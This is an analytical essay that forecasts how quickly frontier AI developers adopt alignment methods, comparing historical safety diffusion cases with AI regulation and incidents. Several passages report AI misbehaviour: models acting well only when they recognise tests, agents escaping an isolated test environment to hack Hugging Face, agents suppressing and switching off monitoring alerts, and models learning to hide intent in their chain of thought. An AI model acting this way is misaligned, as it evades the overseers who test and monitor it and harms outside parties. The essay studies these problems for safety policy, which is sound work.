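**Ease of switching.** In three cases, switching became easier or cheaper while the adopters stayed much the same, so these cases are more informative than comparisons between industries. Encryption spread after certificates became free, Android's programmers moved from C++ to Rust once it was available, and Geneva's nurses cleaned their hands more often once alcohol rub was at the bedside. Low cost is not enough by itself. Lemons were cheap but were adopted slowly, and the smallest charter companies did not take cheap crew resource management courses until the training was compulsory.

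**Private benefit to the adopter** predicted fast adoption in only some cases. Ether made the surgeon's work easier, and Rust seems to save Google's programmers time. But seat belts and flesh-detecting saws protect the people who decide whether to use them, and most people went without. HTTPS spread quickly even though it mainly protects visitors, not the sites that adopt it. Adoption seems to depend on the benefit the adopter expects, minus the trouble of getting it.

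**A binding, enforced rule predicted fast adoption.** The best-designed evidence in any of the cases comes from comparing states with and without seat belt laws. Collision warnings, terrain warnings and train control reached every required aircraft or line only under a mandate. The ignition interlock is the main counterexample, since Congress banned the requirement about a year after it took effect. Ontario's reporting rule led to completed forms but no clear fall in complications. Even under a binding rule, the time it takes to replace existing vehicles and equipment slows adoption. Frontal airbags appeared in the mid-1980s, and Automotive Fleet's *Study Says Automotive Safety Technologies Take Average of 30 Years* (2012) reported that they would not reach 95 percent of vehicles until 2016.

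**A device that is ready when an accident happens.** The three mandates that followed fatal accidents suggest that a device's readiness affects how fast it is adopted even after a law passes. Airlines had a year to install ground proximity warnings, which some already used. TCAS was a tested prototype and took six years, while train control existed only in partial and pilot systems and took twelve. A second accident can also protect a rule already in force. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed at Philadelphia, killing eight people, on a line that was within weeks of getting train control. Congress extended the deadline that year but kept the requirement. Runway collision warnings are the counterexample, because the NTSB's recommendation was still open after 23 years.

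Adoption tended to be faster when few organizations had to agree. The voluntary agreement on automatic braking needed only twenty carmakers to sign. But a small group can also refuse together, as the large saw makers did, or lobby together, as the railroads did for decades. HTTPS spread among millions of site owners, but a few browser makers could press all of them to switch, and a hosting company could switch thousands of customers at once.

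**Visible results.** How visible a method's results were explains the adoption of ether and antisepsis well, but several other cases badly. Lind's scurvy patients recovered within days, and a saw that stops on contact shows its benefit about as clearly as any safety device can, yet citrus and the saw both spread slowly. Site owners never see the interceptions that encryption prevents, so browser makers put a warning on sites without it. Other people can sometimes make the need for a preventive measure visible when its results are not.

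**A professional network** predicted fast adoption. Crew resource management spread through NASA workshops and through supporters who moved to the NTSB and the FAA. But networks also spread resistance, as when London's medical students avoided Lister's method for fear of their examiners.

**Support for faithful use.** Ontario's hospitals adopted the surgical checklist quickly with little support for using it faithfully, so such support does not predict speed. It may predict how much a measure helps, though the evidence is mixed. Feedback improved catheter care in one randomized trial, but team training did not reduce harm in maternity units in another.

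### What reviews of diffusion studies found

*Innovation characteristics and innovation adoption-implementation* (Tornatzky and Klein, 1982) also tested Rogers's five attributes across many innovations. It reviewed 75 articles and found that compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent links to adoption. Few of the articles reported usable numbers, so the review counted how many links were positive and how many were negative. All five usable studies of relative advantage found a positive link. If positive and negative results were equally likely, this would happen by chance 1 time in 32, or about 3 percent.

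Two later reviews measured the strength of each link as a correlation, from −1 to 1. *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior* (Weigel, Hazen and colleagues, 2014) combined 58 studies of information technology. *Innovation attributes and managers' decisions about the adoption of innovations in organizations* (Vagnani and Volpe, 2017) combined 165 studies of organizations.

| Attribute | Tornatzky and Klein, direction | Weigel and colleagues | Vagnani and Volpe |
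|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | 5 of 5 positive | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Compatibility | 10 of 13 positive* | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Complexity | 6 of 7 negative | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| Observability | Too few studies | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Trialability | Too few studies | 0.32 | 0.11 |

*Worked back from the probability that Weigel and colleagues give for this result.

The correlation of 0.39 between relative advantage and adoption is useful but modest. If half of all firms adopt an innovation and half see a large advantage in it, about 70 percent of the firms that see the advantage will adopt it, against 30 percent of the others. The correlation also varies widely, and Weigel and colleagues estimate that its true value lies between 0.15 and 0.69 in 80 percent of settings.

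These figures probably overstate how well a forecaster could predict adoption, because they share the circularity that weakens Rogers's account. Most of the studies asked managers at the same time what they thought of a technology and whether they had adopted it or meant to. Vagnani and Volpe found few objective measures of adoption, and only about 31 percent of the organizations in their sample had adopted anything yet.

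The reviews support private benefit, low switching cost and, less strongly, visible results as predictors of adoption. They also give some support to professional networks, since adoption had a correlation of 0.38 with perceived social pressure in Vagnani and Volpe's review. They did not test whether accidents or harm to outsiders affect adoption, and most of the innovations they covered were business technologies that firms buy for their own advantage.

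### How far thirteen cases can be trusted

Eight predictors, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and the thirteen cases cover at most thirteen of them. The predictors also tend to occur together. Airlines were few, bore much of the harm themselves, and faced a regulator that could ground their aircraft, so we can't tell from the three aviation cases which of these mattered most.

Selection bias is a more serious problem, and adding failed techniques only partly solves it. Historians mostly write about techniques that spread, or that failed after a long public fight. People know about flesh-detecting saws because Gass fought for them for two decades, while a device whose inventor gave up after a year leaves almost no record. Nearly every documented case therefore has a determined champion, so the cases can't show whether champions make a difference.

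Hindsight affects the ratings too. Knowing that Google now uses Rust makes it easier to call Rust competitive, and knowing that few people bought the early saws makes it easier to call them uncompetitive. Facts recorded before the outcome, such as the price of a certificate or the memory that garbage collection needs, are less open to this bias. The ranking below gives most weight to predictors supported by such facts or by a comparison group, and a few more cases could easily change its lower half.

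| Rank | Predictor | Best support | Main counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Binding, enforced rule | Seat belt laws compared across states | Ignition interlock |
| 2 | Low cost of switching | HTTPS, Rust and bedside alcohol rub | Lemon juice |
| 3 | Private benefit | Mansfield's twelve innovations; the later reviews | Seat belts |
| 4 | Ready device when an accident strikes | Time from law to full installation | Runway collision warnings |
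| 5 | Visible results | Ether against antisepsis; the later reviews | Flesh-detecting saws |
| 6 | Support for faithful use | Feedback trial in catheter care | Maternity team training |
| 7 | Few adopters | Automatic braking agreement | Saw makers |
| 8 | Professional network | Crew resource management | Resistance to Lister in London |

The ranking of the first two predictors, rules and the burden of switching, depends on the question. Rules have stronger evidence behind them for reaching the last holdouts. But regulators usually wait until a workable device exists, so rules are little help in predicting how soon the first adopter will act. The burden of switching predicts that better, and HTTPS and Rust show that it can fall suddenly after decades of little change.

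## How AI developers differ from earlier adopters

Frontier developers can change their products faster than any adopter in the historical cases could. But they have less reason than an airline to adopt a method that mainly protects other people, and they find it harder to tell whether such a method works. The table shows how the eight predictors apply to frontier developers.

| Predictor | Frontier developers | Favors |
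|---|---|---|
| Binding, enforced rule | New laws mostly require disclosure and testing, not a particular method | Delay, for now |
| Low cost of switching | Depends on the method's alignment tax | Either |
| Private benefit | Large if the method improves the product, small if it only protects outsiders | Either |
| Ready device when an accident strikes | Isolation and monitoring exist; reliable alignment does not | Either |
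| Visible results | Models may behave differently in tests | Delay |
| Support for faithful use | Companies can automate checks, but outsiders rarely verify them | Either |
| Few adopters | About ten companies | Speed |
| Professional network | Researchers read the same papers and change employers | Speed |

### What favors speed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades developers' safety practices, covers nine companies, fewer than half the number of carmakers that signed the automatic braking agreement. A developer trains a model once and serves it from its own data centers, so a few managers can approve a change that reaches every user at once. The change doesn't depend on individual workers repeating it, unlike a hospital practice that nurses must remember twenty times an hour.

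Developers also replace their models within months. Suppose a company releases a new main model every six months and withdraws each one after a year. If it builds a method into every new model from today, all its models will have the method within a year, while cars without a new device stay on the road for more than twenty years. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, however, other people can keep running old copies for as long as they like.

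When developers replace models quickly, a safety method that worked on one model may not work on the next. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The two versions differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A developer that tested a method on last year's model will be tempted to make the same argument, but it has to repeat the tests for each release.

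Like the supporters of crew resource management, researchers at rival AI companies follow the same literature and often move between employers, so lack of awareness is unlikely to hold a method back. But companies keep many details of their training secret, so a competitor may know that a method exists without knowing how to make it work.

### What favors delay

Competition discourages delay, since a rival may release its model while a cautious company is still testing. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) notes that the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, named competitive pressure as a reason companies give risk management less priority.

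Developers suffer most of the harm from common failures, because customers leave a product that gives wrong answers. They suffer much less of the harm from rare, serious failures. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The break-in harmed another company, and no AI researcher shared the risk as a pilot shares the risk of a crash with passengers.

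It is also difficult to show that a method prevents rare failures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) points out that most AI research tries to show what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what it will never do. If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one in a million tasks therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use.

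No number of trials is enough if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Let *f* be the true failure rate and *q* the share of tests that the model recognizes, and suppose that it always behaves well in those. Testers then observe a failure rate of

(1 − *q*) × *f*

Suppose a developer applies a new method and the observed rate of misbehavior falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The test results would be the same whether the method made the model ten times safer or only made it recognize 90 percent of tests and behave well in them. Hospital staff similarly clean their hands more often when they are observed, and some hospitals use hidden sensors to get around this. A developer can monitor its model in real use, but the model may respond to signs of monitoring there too.

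Independent checks would help, but they seem to be rare. Navaie examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an outside replication, an audit, or an attempt to break its main claim by an external red team (people who attack a system to find its flaws). He coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations, so the researchers are not hiding the weakness of their evidence.

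### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, the cost *c* in the adopter's inequality, may be a one-time or a continuing expense. A change to the training data may add a cost only once per model, while other methods cost money every time the model runs. For example, if a second model checks each action an agent takes, and the checks cost 5 percent as much as running the agent, a company that spends $2 billion a year running agents pays another $100 million a year.

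Some alignment researchers argue that the alignment tax is often negative, meaning that a safety method benefits the developer overall. Their main example is training on human preferences, which turns a model that mostly continues whatever text it receives into one that follows instructions. This made models better behaved and much more useful, and companies adopted it for commercial reasons. On this view, researchers should look for more methods like it, because companies would need them to compete.

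Critics reply that the gain comes from only part of the method. Raters reward both helpful and harmless answers. If a developer told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as useful and refuse fewer requests, so rewarding harmlessness still has a drawback. The method also leaves a company worse off if it could have gained more by spending the same money on another improvement.

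A more serious reply is that the method may hide failures instead of fixing them. Raters can only mark down bad behavior they notice, so training removes the visible failures and leaves the others. It may even reward a model for making poor work look good. The developer would see steady improvement and have less reason to look for deeper problems.

Such training makes present models less ready to explain how to make weapons, so some critics go too far when they conclude that it makes the overall situation worse for these models. But good behavior after this training is weak evidence that no hidden failures remain. A negative tax on today's products also doesn't show that a much more capable system would be cheaper to build safely than unsafely.

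Developers' incentives predict adoption better than whether a method removes hidden failures. Companies will quickly adopt a method that improves the product, whether or not it removes those failures, and will be slower to adopt one that only finds them. Surgeons adopted ether faster than antisepsis for much the same reason.

### Pressure and inconvenience

In another model, which some alignment researchers use informally, a developer adopts a sufficiently reliable method when the pressure to use it exceeds the inconvenience. Pressure can come from the company's leaders and employees, or from customers, investors and governments. This pressure includes motives that the adopter's inequality leaves out. For example, companies spend money on animal welfare and cutting pollution partly because their staff or customers want them to.

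A safety method can also be inconvenient for reasons other than cost. Suppose a method required a company to write its training code in Haskell, a programming language less prone to bugs than Python. Machine learning is not inherently harder in Haskell, but engineers would resist because nearly all the existing tools are in Python. Other methods need large numbers of human raters, whom many researchers dislike managing, or an independent red team whose objections the company takes seriously. A company that is good at running huge computations may be bad at managing raters and at listening to a red team.

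The model separates three reasons why a good method might go unused.

- **There was almost no pressure.** This seems unlikely for an easy method at the leading companies, because some of their leaders and many of their staff care about safety.
- **The company cared, but the method was too awkward.** Here, researchers can help by turning the method into software that works with existing tools. Let's Encrypt did this for web encryption.
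- **The method made the product uncompetitive.** Ordinary pressure will rarely be enough, and a rule that also binds competitors may be necessary.

Nobody measures inconvenience or pressure, so the adoption model can be made to fit any outcome afterwards. It becomes useful only if someone estimates both before the developer decides whether to adopt a method. Engineers can estimate inconvenience from how many weeks of work the method needs and how much it slows the AI model. Pressure is harder to estimate, and it can change within days of an accident.

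### Slow diffusion, or adoption within weeks

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise factory output because owners first had to redesign their factories. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, because organizations in those areas need evidence that it is reliable. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads could be only slightly more ambitious than the last.

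Among about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

The opposing view is that AI companies take only weeks to adopt whatever helps them. They compete for the same customers and can use a published method as soon as their engineers get it working. On this view, slow adoption of alignment methods would mean that companies did not want them.

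These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly describing hospitals, courts and other organizations that use AI, while the opposing view is about the companies that build it. The disagreement that matters here is about where the defenses belong. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main protection against misuse and misalignment should lie outside the model, in measures such as email filters, stronger security and screening of orders for dangerous materials. If they are right, thousands of organizations have to act, and the slow historical cases are the better guide. If most of the protection instead has to come from training and monitoring the model, a few companies can provide it quickly.

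The Hugging Face breach is evidence against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They hold that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, and that a system that behaves badly will fail in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones. But the agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the harm was small and that better security at Hugging Face might have prevented it.

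Their essay also suggests that safety helps a company commercially when harm is easy to trace to its product. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most careful and is now the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media companies did not face similar consequences, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone than that a car hit them. AI developers face both situations. OpenAI itself traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, but families who blame a chatbot for a suicide have to prove the connection in court.

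### Uneven uptake and the dropped pause pledge

Some advocates of regulation argue that voluntary adoption could make things worse. If no law requires a safety method, cautious companies adopt it and slow down, while careless ones ignore it and build better models. Those models attract investment and help the careless companies develop the next ones faster, so new safety research would put them ahead.

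The size of the effect depends on how much caution slows a company down. Suppose two companies start with equally capable models. The careless one doubles its models' capability every year, and the cautious one takes 10 percent longer for each doubling. After five years, the careless company's models are 32 times as capable as they were at the start and the cautious company's about 23 times, which puts the cautious company five and a half months behind. One good idea might close that gap, but not if a small lead kept making the leader faster.

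So far the careful companies have not fallen behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, and they also make some of the most capable models. The companies with failing grades are xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But wealth could explain the high grades, because rich companies can afford large safety teams. Caution did cost Anthropic a Pentagon contract, which it lost after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic's grade was the highest but still only a C+, so the index does not include a company that has given up a great deal for safety.

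Anthropic's conduct shows how competition can undo a commitment. In February 2026 it dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, which one reviewer called a "moving goalpost." The institute says some companies cited what their competitors might do.

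Rogers would call this discontinuance, although the companies gave up a promise rather than a practice. Such a pledge is easy to keep while models are far from the danger level and hard to keep once they approach it, so it is poor evidence that the company will pause. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made it conditional on several companies and countries stopping together under terms everyone could verify, and none defined what would trigger a pause.

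Regulation can end a race to the bottom on safety if it reaches every competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such races in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining, which ended once the law made companies bear the cost of their own carelessness. But the three AI companies with failing grades are American, Chinese and French, so no single government can bind them all.

### Laws and accords in December 2026

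Developers now face binding rules in Europe and several American states, and a voluntary agreement with the White House.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Have outside experts test very capable models, monitor models after release, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
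| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases |
| Illinois' SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, a board committee |

The European Union has the strongest powers. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the European maximum would be $600 million, so a 1 in 30 chance of that fine each year would be enough to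 justify a safety measure that costs $20 million a year. New York's fine would not justify the measure even if it were certain, because it is smaller than the measure's yearly cost.

These fines punish breaches of the duties in the table, none of which specifies an alignment method. A company could publish a framework and report its incidents on time without changing how it trains its models, as Ontario's hospitals filled in checklists without a clear fall in complications. The Future of Life Institute found that existing frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. Outside testing in Europe and audits in Illinois are more promising because outsiders examine what the company does. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that large developers must send New York regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models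 they use internally. These summaries could reveal dangers in models that the public never sees.

Europe has moved quickly compared with the older cases. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers disputed how far the law reached. In November, the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen was more cautious, saying that the office had sent both companies further questions on November 6 and that an investigation was possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

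IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the White House accord as one page long, with no enforceable requirements. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Like the carmakers' braking agreement, it commits the main competitors at the same time. But an outside body could test the carmakers' promise on a track, while the accord mostly calls for committees and reviews. The accord may matter more in court. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note, argues that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

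AI developers face little international pressure yet. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but it was not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Even if it were operating, it would inform governments but not require developers to do anything.

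### Whether AI accidents work as air crashes did

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on November 16. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

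OpenAI responded quickly. In a report on August 26, five weeks after the announcement, it said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also said it had created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. These are mostly familiar security practices that OpenAI could adopt at once. Similarly, after the crash of TWA Flight 514, the FAA took three weeks to require a device that some airlines already used.

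The changes limit what agents can reach and help OpenAI notice what they do. They do not make an agent less likely to attempt an escape, and the monitoring has weaknesses. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The alerts may have been suppressed before the August changes, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both findings. But the findings suggest that no reliable way of preventing such behavior was ready when the breach happened. For that problem, the better comparison is the Grand Canyon collision of 1956, which started a three-decade search for a collision-avoidance device.

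OpenAI's disclosures also fell well short of what aviation requires. The complaint alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. An airline can't conceal a crash, and the NTSB investigates it independently. Virkkunen said Brussels had learned of some AI incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

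In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI company has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If OpenAI's reply is accurate, it also supports a rule covering every developer, just as the FAA's requirement for ground proximity warnings applied to other airlines as well as TWA.

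The suit could still lead to something like a mandate for one company. Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. The penalties may be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which might be far more.

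Nobody died in the breach, so it probably created less pressure than a crash would. Kroll and colleagues observe that organizations often adopt and enforce safety practices only after a disaster, even though people inside them usually knew of the danger beforehand. According to the complaint, OpenAI also knew of the danger, having warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

Developers do have one advantage over airlines, because their near misses are common enough to count. If OpenAI had 80 incidents before its new safeguards and the safeguards halved the rate, the same amount of testing would then produce about 40. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 times. But if OpenAI also improved its monitoring and found incidents it used to miss, the count could rise while the true rate fell. An outsider would therefore need to know both the number of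 incidents and how the company had looked for them. The European Commission's November questions cover part of this. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked how many incidents occurred, which models caused them, and how the companies corrected their practices.

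## Forecasting how quickly AI developers will take up an alignment method

Reference-class forecasting estimates how long something will take from how long similar things took. Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea with Amos Tversky, illustrated it with a textbook he helped write in the 1970s. His team guessed that the book needed about two more years. One member, an expert on school curricula, then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team finished the book eight years later.

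A forecaster chooses comparable past cases, looks at the range of their outcomes, and adjusts for known differences between those cases and the new one. For alignment methods, choosing the cases is the hard part, because few companies have adopted such methods.

### How the choice of cases changes the answer

The historical cases suggest three classes: medical practice, aviation devices that regulators required, and changes to software.

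| Class | Case | Starting event | Level of use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical practice | Average of nine procedures | Landmark trial submitted | Half of patients | About 17 years |
| Mandated aviation devices | TCAS | Tests on airline flights, 1981 | All required airliners, 1993 | 12 years |
| Mandated aviation devices | TCAS | Law of 1987 | All required airliners, 1993 | 6 years |
| Mandated aviation devices | Ground proximity warnings | FAA rule of 1974 | Deadline of 1975 | 1 year, plus extensions |
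| Software changes | Rust in Android | Rust 1.0, 2015 | Half of new low-level code, 2025 | 10 years |
| Software changes | HTTPS | Mid-1990s launch | 80% of pages, 2020 | About 25 years |
| Software changes | HTTPS | Free certificates, 2015 | 80% of pages, 2020 | About 4 years |

Adoption times range from 1 year to about 25, and the HTTPS figure varies sixfold depending on which event it is measured from. Medical practice is a poor guide to how soon a company will act, because it depends on hundreds of thousands of doctors deciding patient by patient. The aviation cases involve a rule that names a device, and no AI law names an alignment method. The software cases are the closest match, but there are only two.

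Mansfield's study of twelve industrial innovations is a better guide to how a method spreads between companies. The innovations took 1 to 15 years, and just under 8 on average, to reach half the large firms in an industry. AI developers replace their models far more often than steelmakers replace ovens, so adoption will probably be faster, but engineers still need time to make a new method work. Dividing Mansfield's times by four gives 3 months to nearly 4 years, with an average of about 2 years. Four is a guess, and dividing by two would give an average of about 4 years, while dividing by eight would give about 1 year.

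### Five cases from AI

Frontier developers have already adopted a few safety practices, which provide a small set of cases for checking guesses about how quickly they will adopt an alignment method. "Several developers" here means at least three.

| Practice | Published | First documented use | Several developers | Months to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | June 2017 | January 2022 | July 2023 | 55 and 73 |
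| Anthropic's written constitution | December 2022 | March 2023 | December 2024, counting a related method | 3 and 24 |
| Written safety policies | September 2023 | September 2023 | By August 2024 | 0 and 11 |
| Interpretability in pre-release checks | October 2023, disputed | September 2025 | Unknown | 23 and unknown |
| Keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought | March 2025 | August 2025, perhaps earlier | Unknown | 5 or less, and unknown |

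In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training systems on human preferences, which they tested on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI made a language model trained this way the default for its business customers in January 2022, and by July 2023 Anthropic and Meta had also described training language models with the method. OpenAI took 55 months to make that change counting from the 2017 paper, but 16 months counting from September 2020, when it showed that the method improved a language model's summaries.

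Anthropic's constitution method has a model criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles, so that AI feedback replaces some of the human ratings. Anthropic used it in Claude within three months of publishing it. In December 2024, DeepSeek described using the approach in its V3 model, and OpenAI published a related method that trains models to reason about written safety rules. A forecaster who counts only Anthropic's exact method as adoption would have to record the adoption date for several developers as unknown.

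A written safety policy covers a company rather than a single model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The August 2024 edition compared three policies. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one and twenty had promised to. But only eight of the twelve policies set conditions for halting development, and only seven committed the company to tests that draw out a model's full abilities.

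Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. Its starting date is debatable, but in October 2023 Anthropic published a way of splitting a small model's activity into thousands of recognizable features. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, reports using interpretability tools in a pre-release evaluation for the first time. A later Anthropic system card includes tests that suppress a model's internal signs of recognizing that it is being tested. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now uses similar tools during training, with probes that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. The table does not count this use because it is not a pre-release check.

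### Why the chain-of-thought rule is hard to follow

Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of bad intent. But OpenAI found in March 2025 that models punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. The safer practice is to keep the chain of thought away from whatever grades the model in training. In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* stated that the company had put no direct pressure on either model's chain of thought. OpenAI had made a similar statement about o1 in September 2024, so it was probably following the practice before it published the evidence.

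Anthropic has accidentally broken the rule against exposing chains of thought to graders at least twice. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes the errors. One exposed a small number of Claude Opus 4.6's chains of thought. Another exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's and also affected two earlier models. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it, too, had found limited accidental grading of chains of thought in some released models, and that it had fixed the fault and found no clear evidence of harm to monitoring.

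Redwood estimates that checking 100 random training samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 percent of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 contain none is about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding it. Redwood adds that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought in its risk assessments, so these failures are weak evidence about how carefully it does the rest of its safety work.

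A company can also weaken chain-of-thought monitoring while following the rule that graders must not see the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper from researchers at several companies, points out that developers may use what they read in the chain of thought to fix their training tasks. Over several training runs, this could favor models whose reasoning reveals less. An outsider who asked only whether graders see the chain of thought would not notice this effect.

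### What the five cases can support

The median time to first use in the five cases is 5 months. The median time to use by three developers is at least 24 months, because two of the cases had run for 38 and 21 months by December 2026 without documented use by three developers. Undocumented use could make the true times shorter.

The set also leaves out methods that nobody adopted. In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a human judge, and the method appears to have no documented use in a released model. If the set included a few such cases, the median might not exist, because most methods might never reach three developers.

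Publication is a poor starting date for measuring adoption time when the inventor is also the first adopter. In March 2026, OpenAI reported a new safety measurement of how well GPT-5.4 Thinking can control its own chain of thought. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the measurement appeared alongside the study that introduced it, so the lag from publication was zero. A university group with the same idea would have had to persuade a company to try it.

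### A worked forecast

The forecast below is in months from when researchers publish evidence that a method works on a language model. It assumes that the method is sound and that no new law requires it. Each cell gives low, central and high estimates, all of which are judgments. The low and high estimates are meant to leave a 10 percent chance of a shorter time and a 10 percent chance of a longer one.

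| Stage | Improves the product | Neutral | Costs capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof on a large model | 2 / 6 / 18 | 3 / 9 / 24 | 3 / 12 / 36 |
| First regular use | 1 / 3 / 9 | 2 / 6 / 18 | 6 / 18 / 48 |
| Spread to three developers | 3 / 9 / 24 | 6 / 18 / 48 | 12 / 36 / 96 |
| Coverage of their main models | 2 / 6 / 12 | 3 / 9 / 24 | 6 / 12 / 36 |
| Faithful use | 3 / 9 / 30 | 4 / 12 / 36 | 6 / 18 / 48 |
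| **Total** | **11 / 33 / 93** | **18 / 54 / 150** | **33 / 96 / 264** |

Showing that a method works on a large model takes only two or three months if its inventors work at a frontier developer and have already tested it there. The central estimates allow time for a separate team to replicate the result. The high estimates approach the 39 months between "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) and "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020). A method with drawbacks takes longer because researchers have to measure those as well as the benefits.

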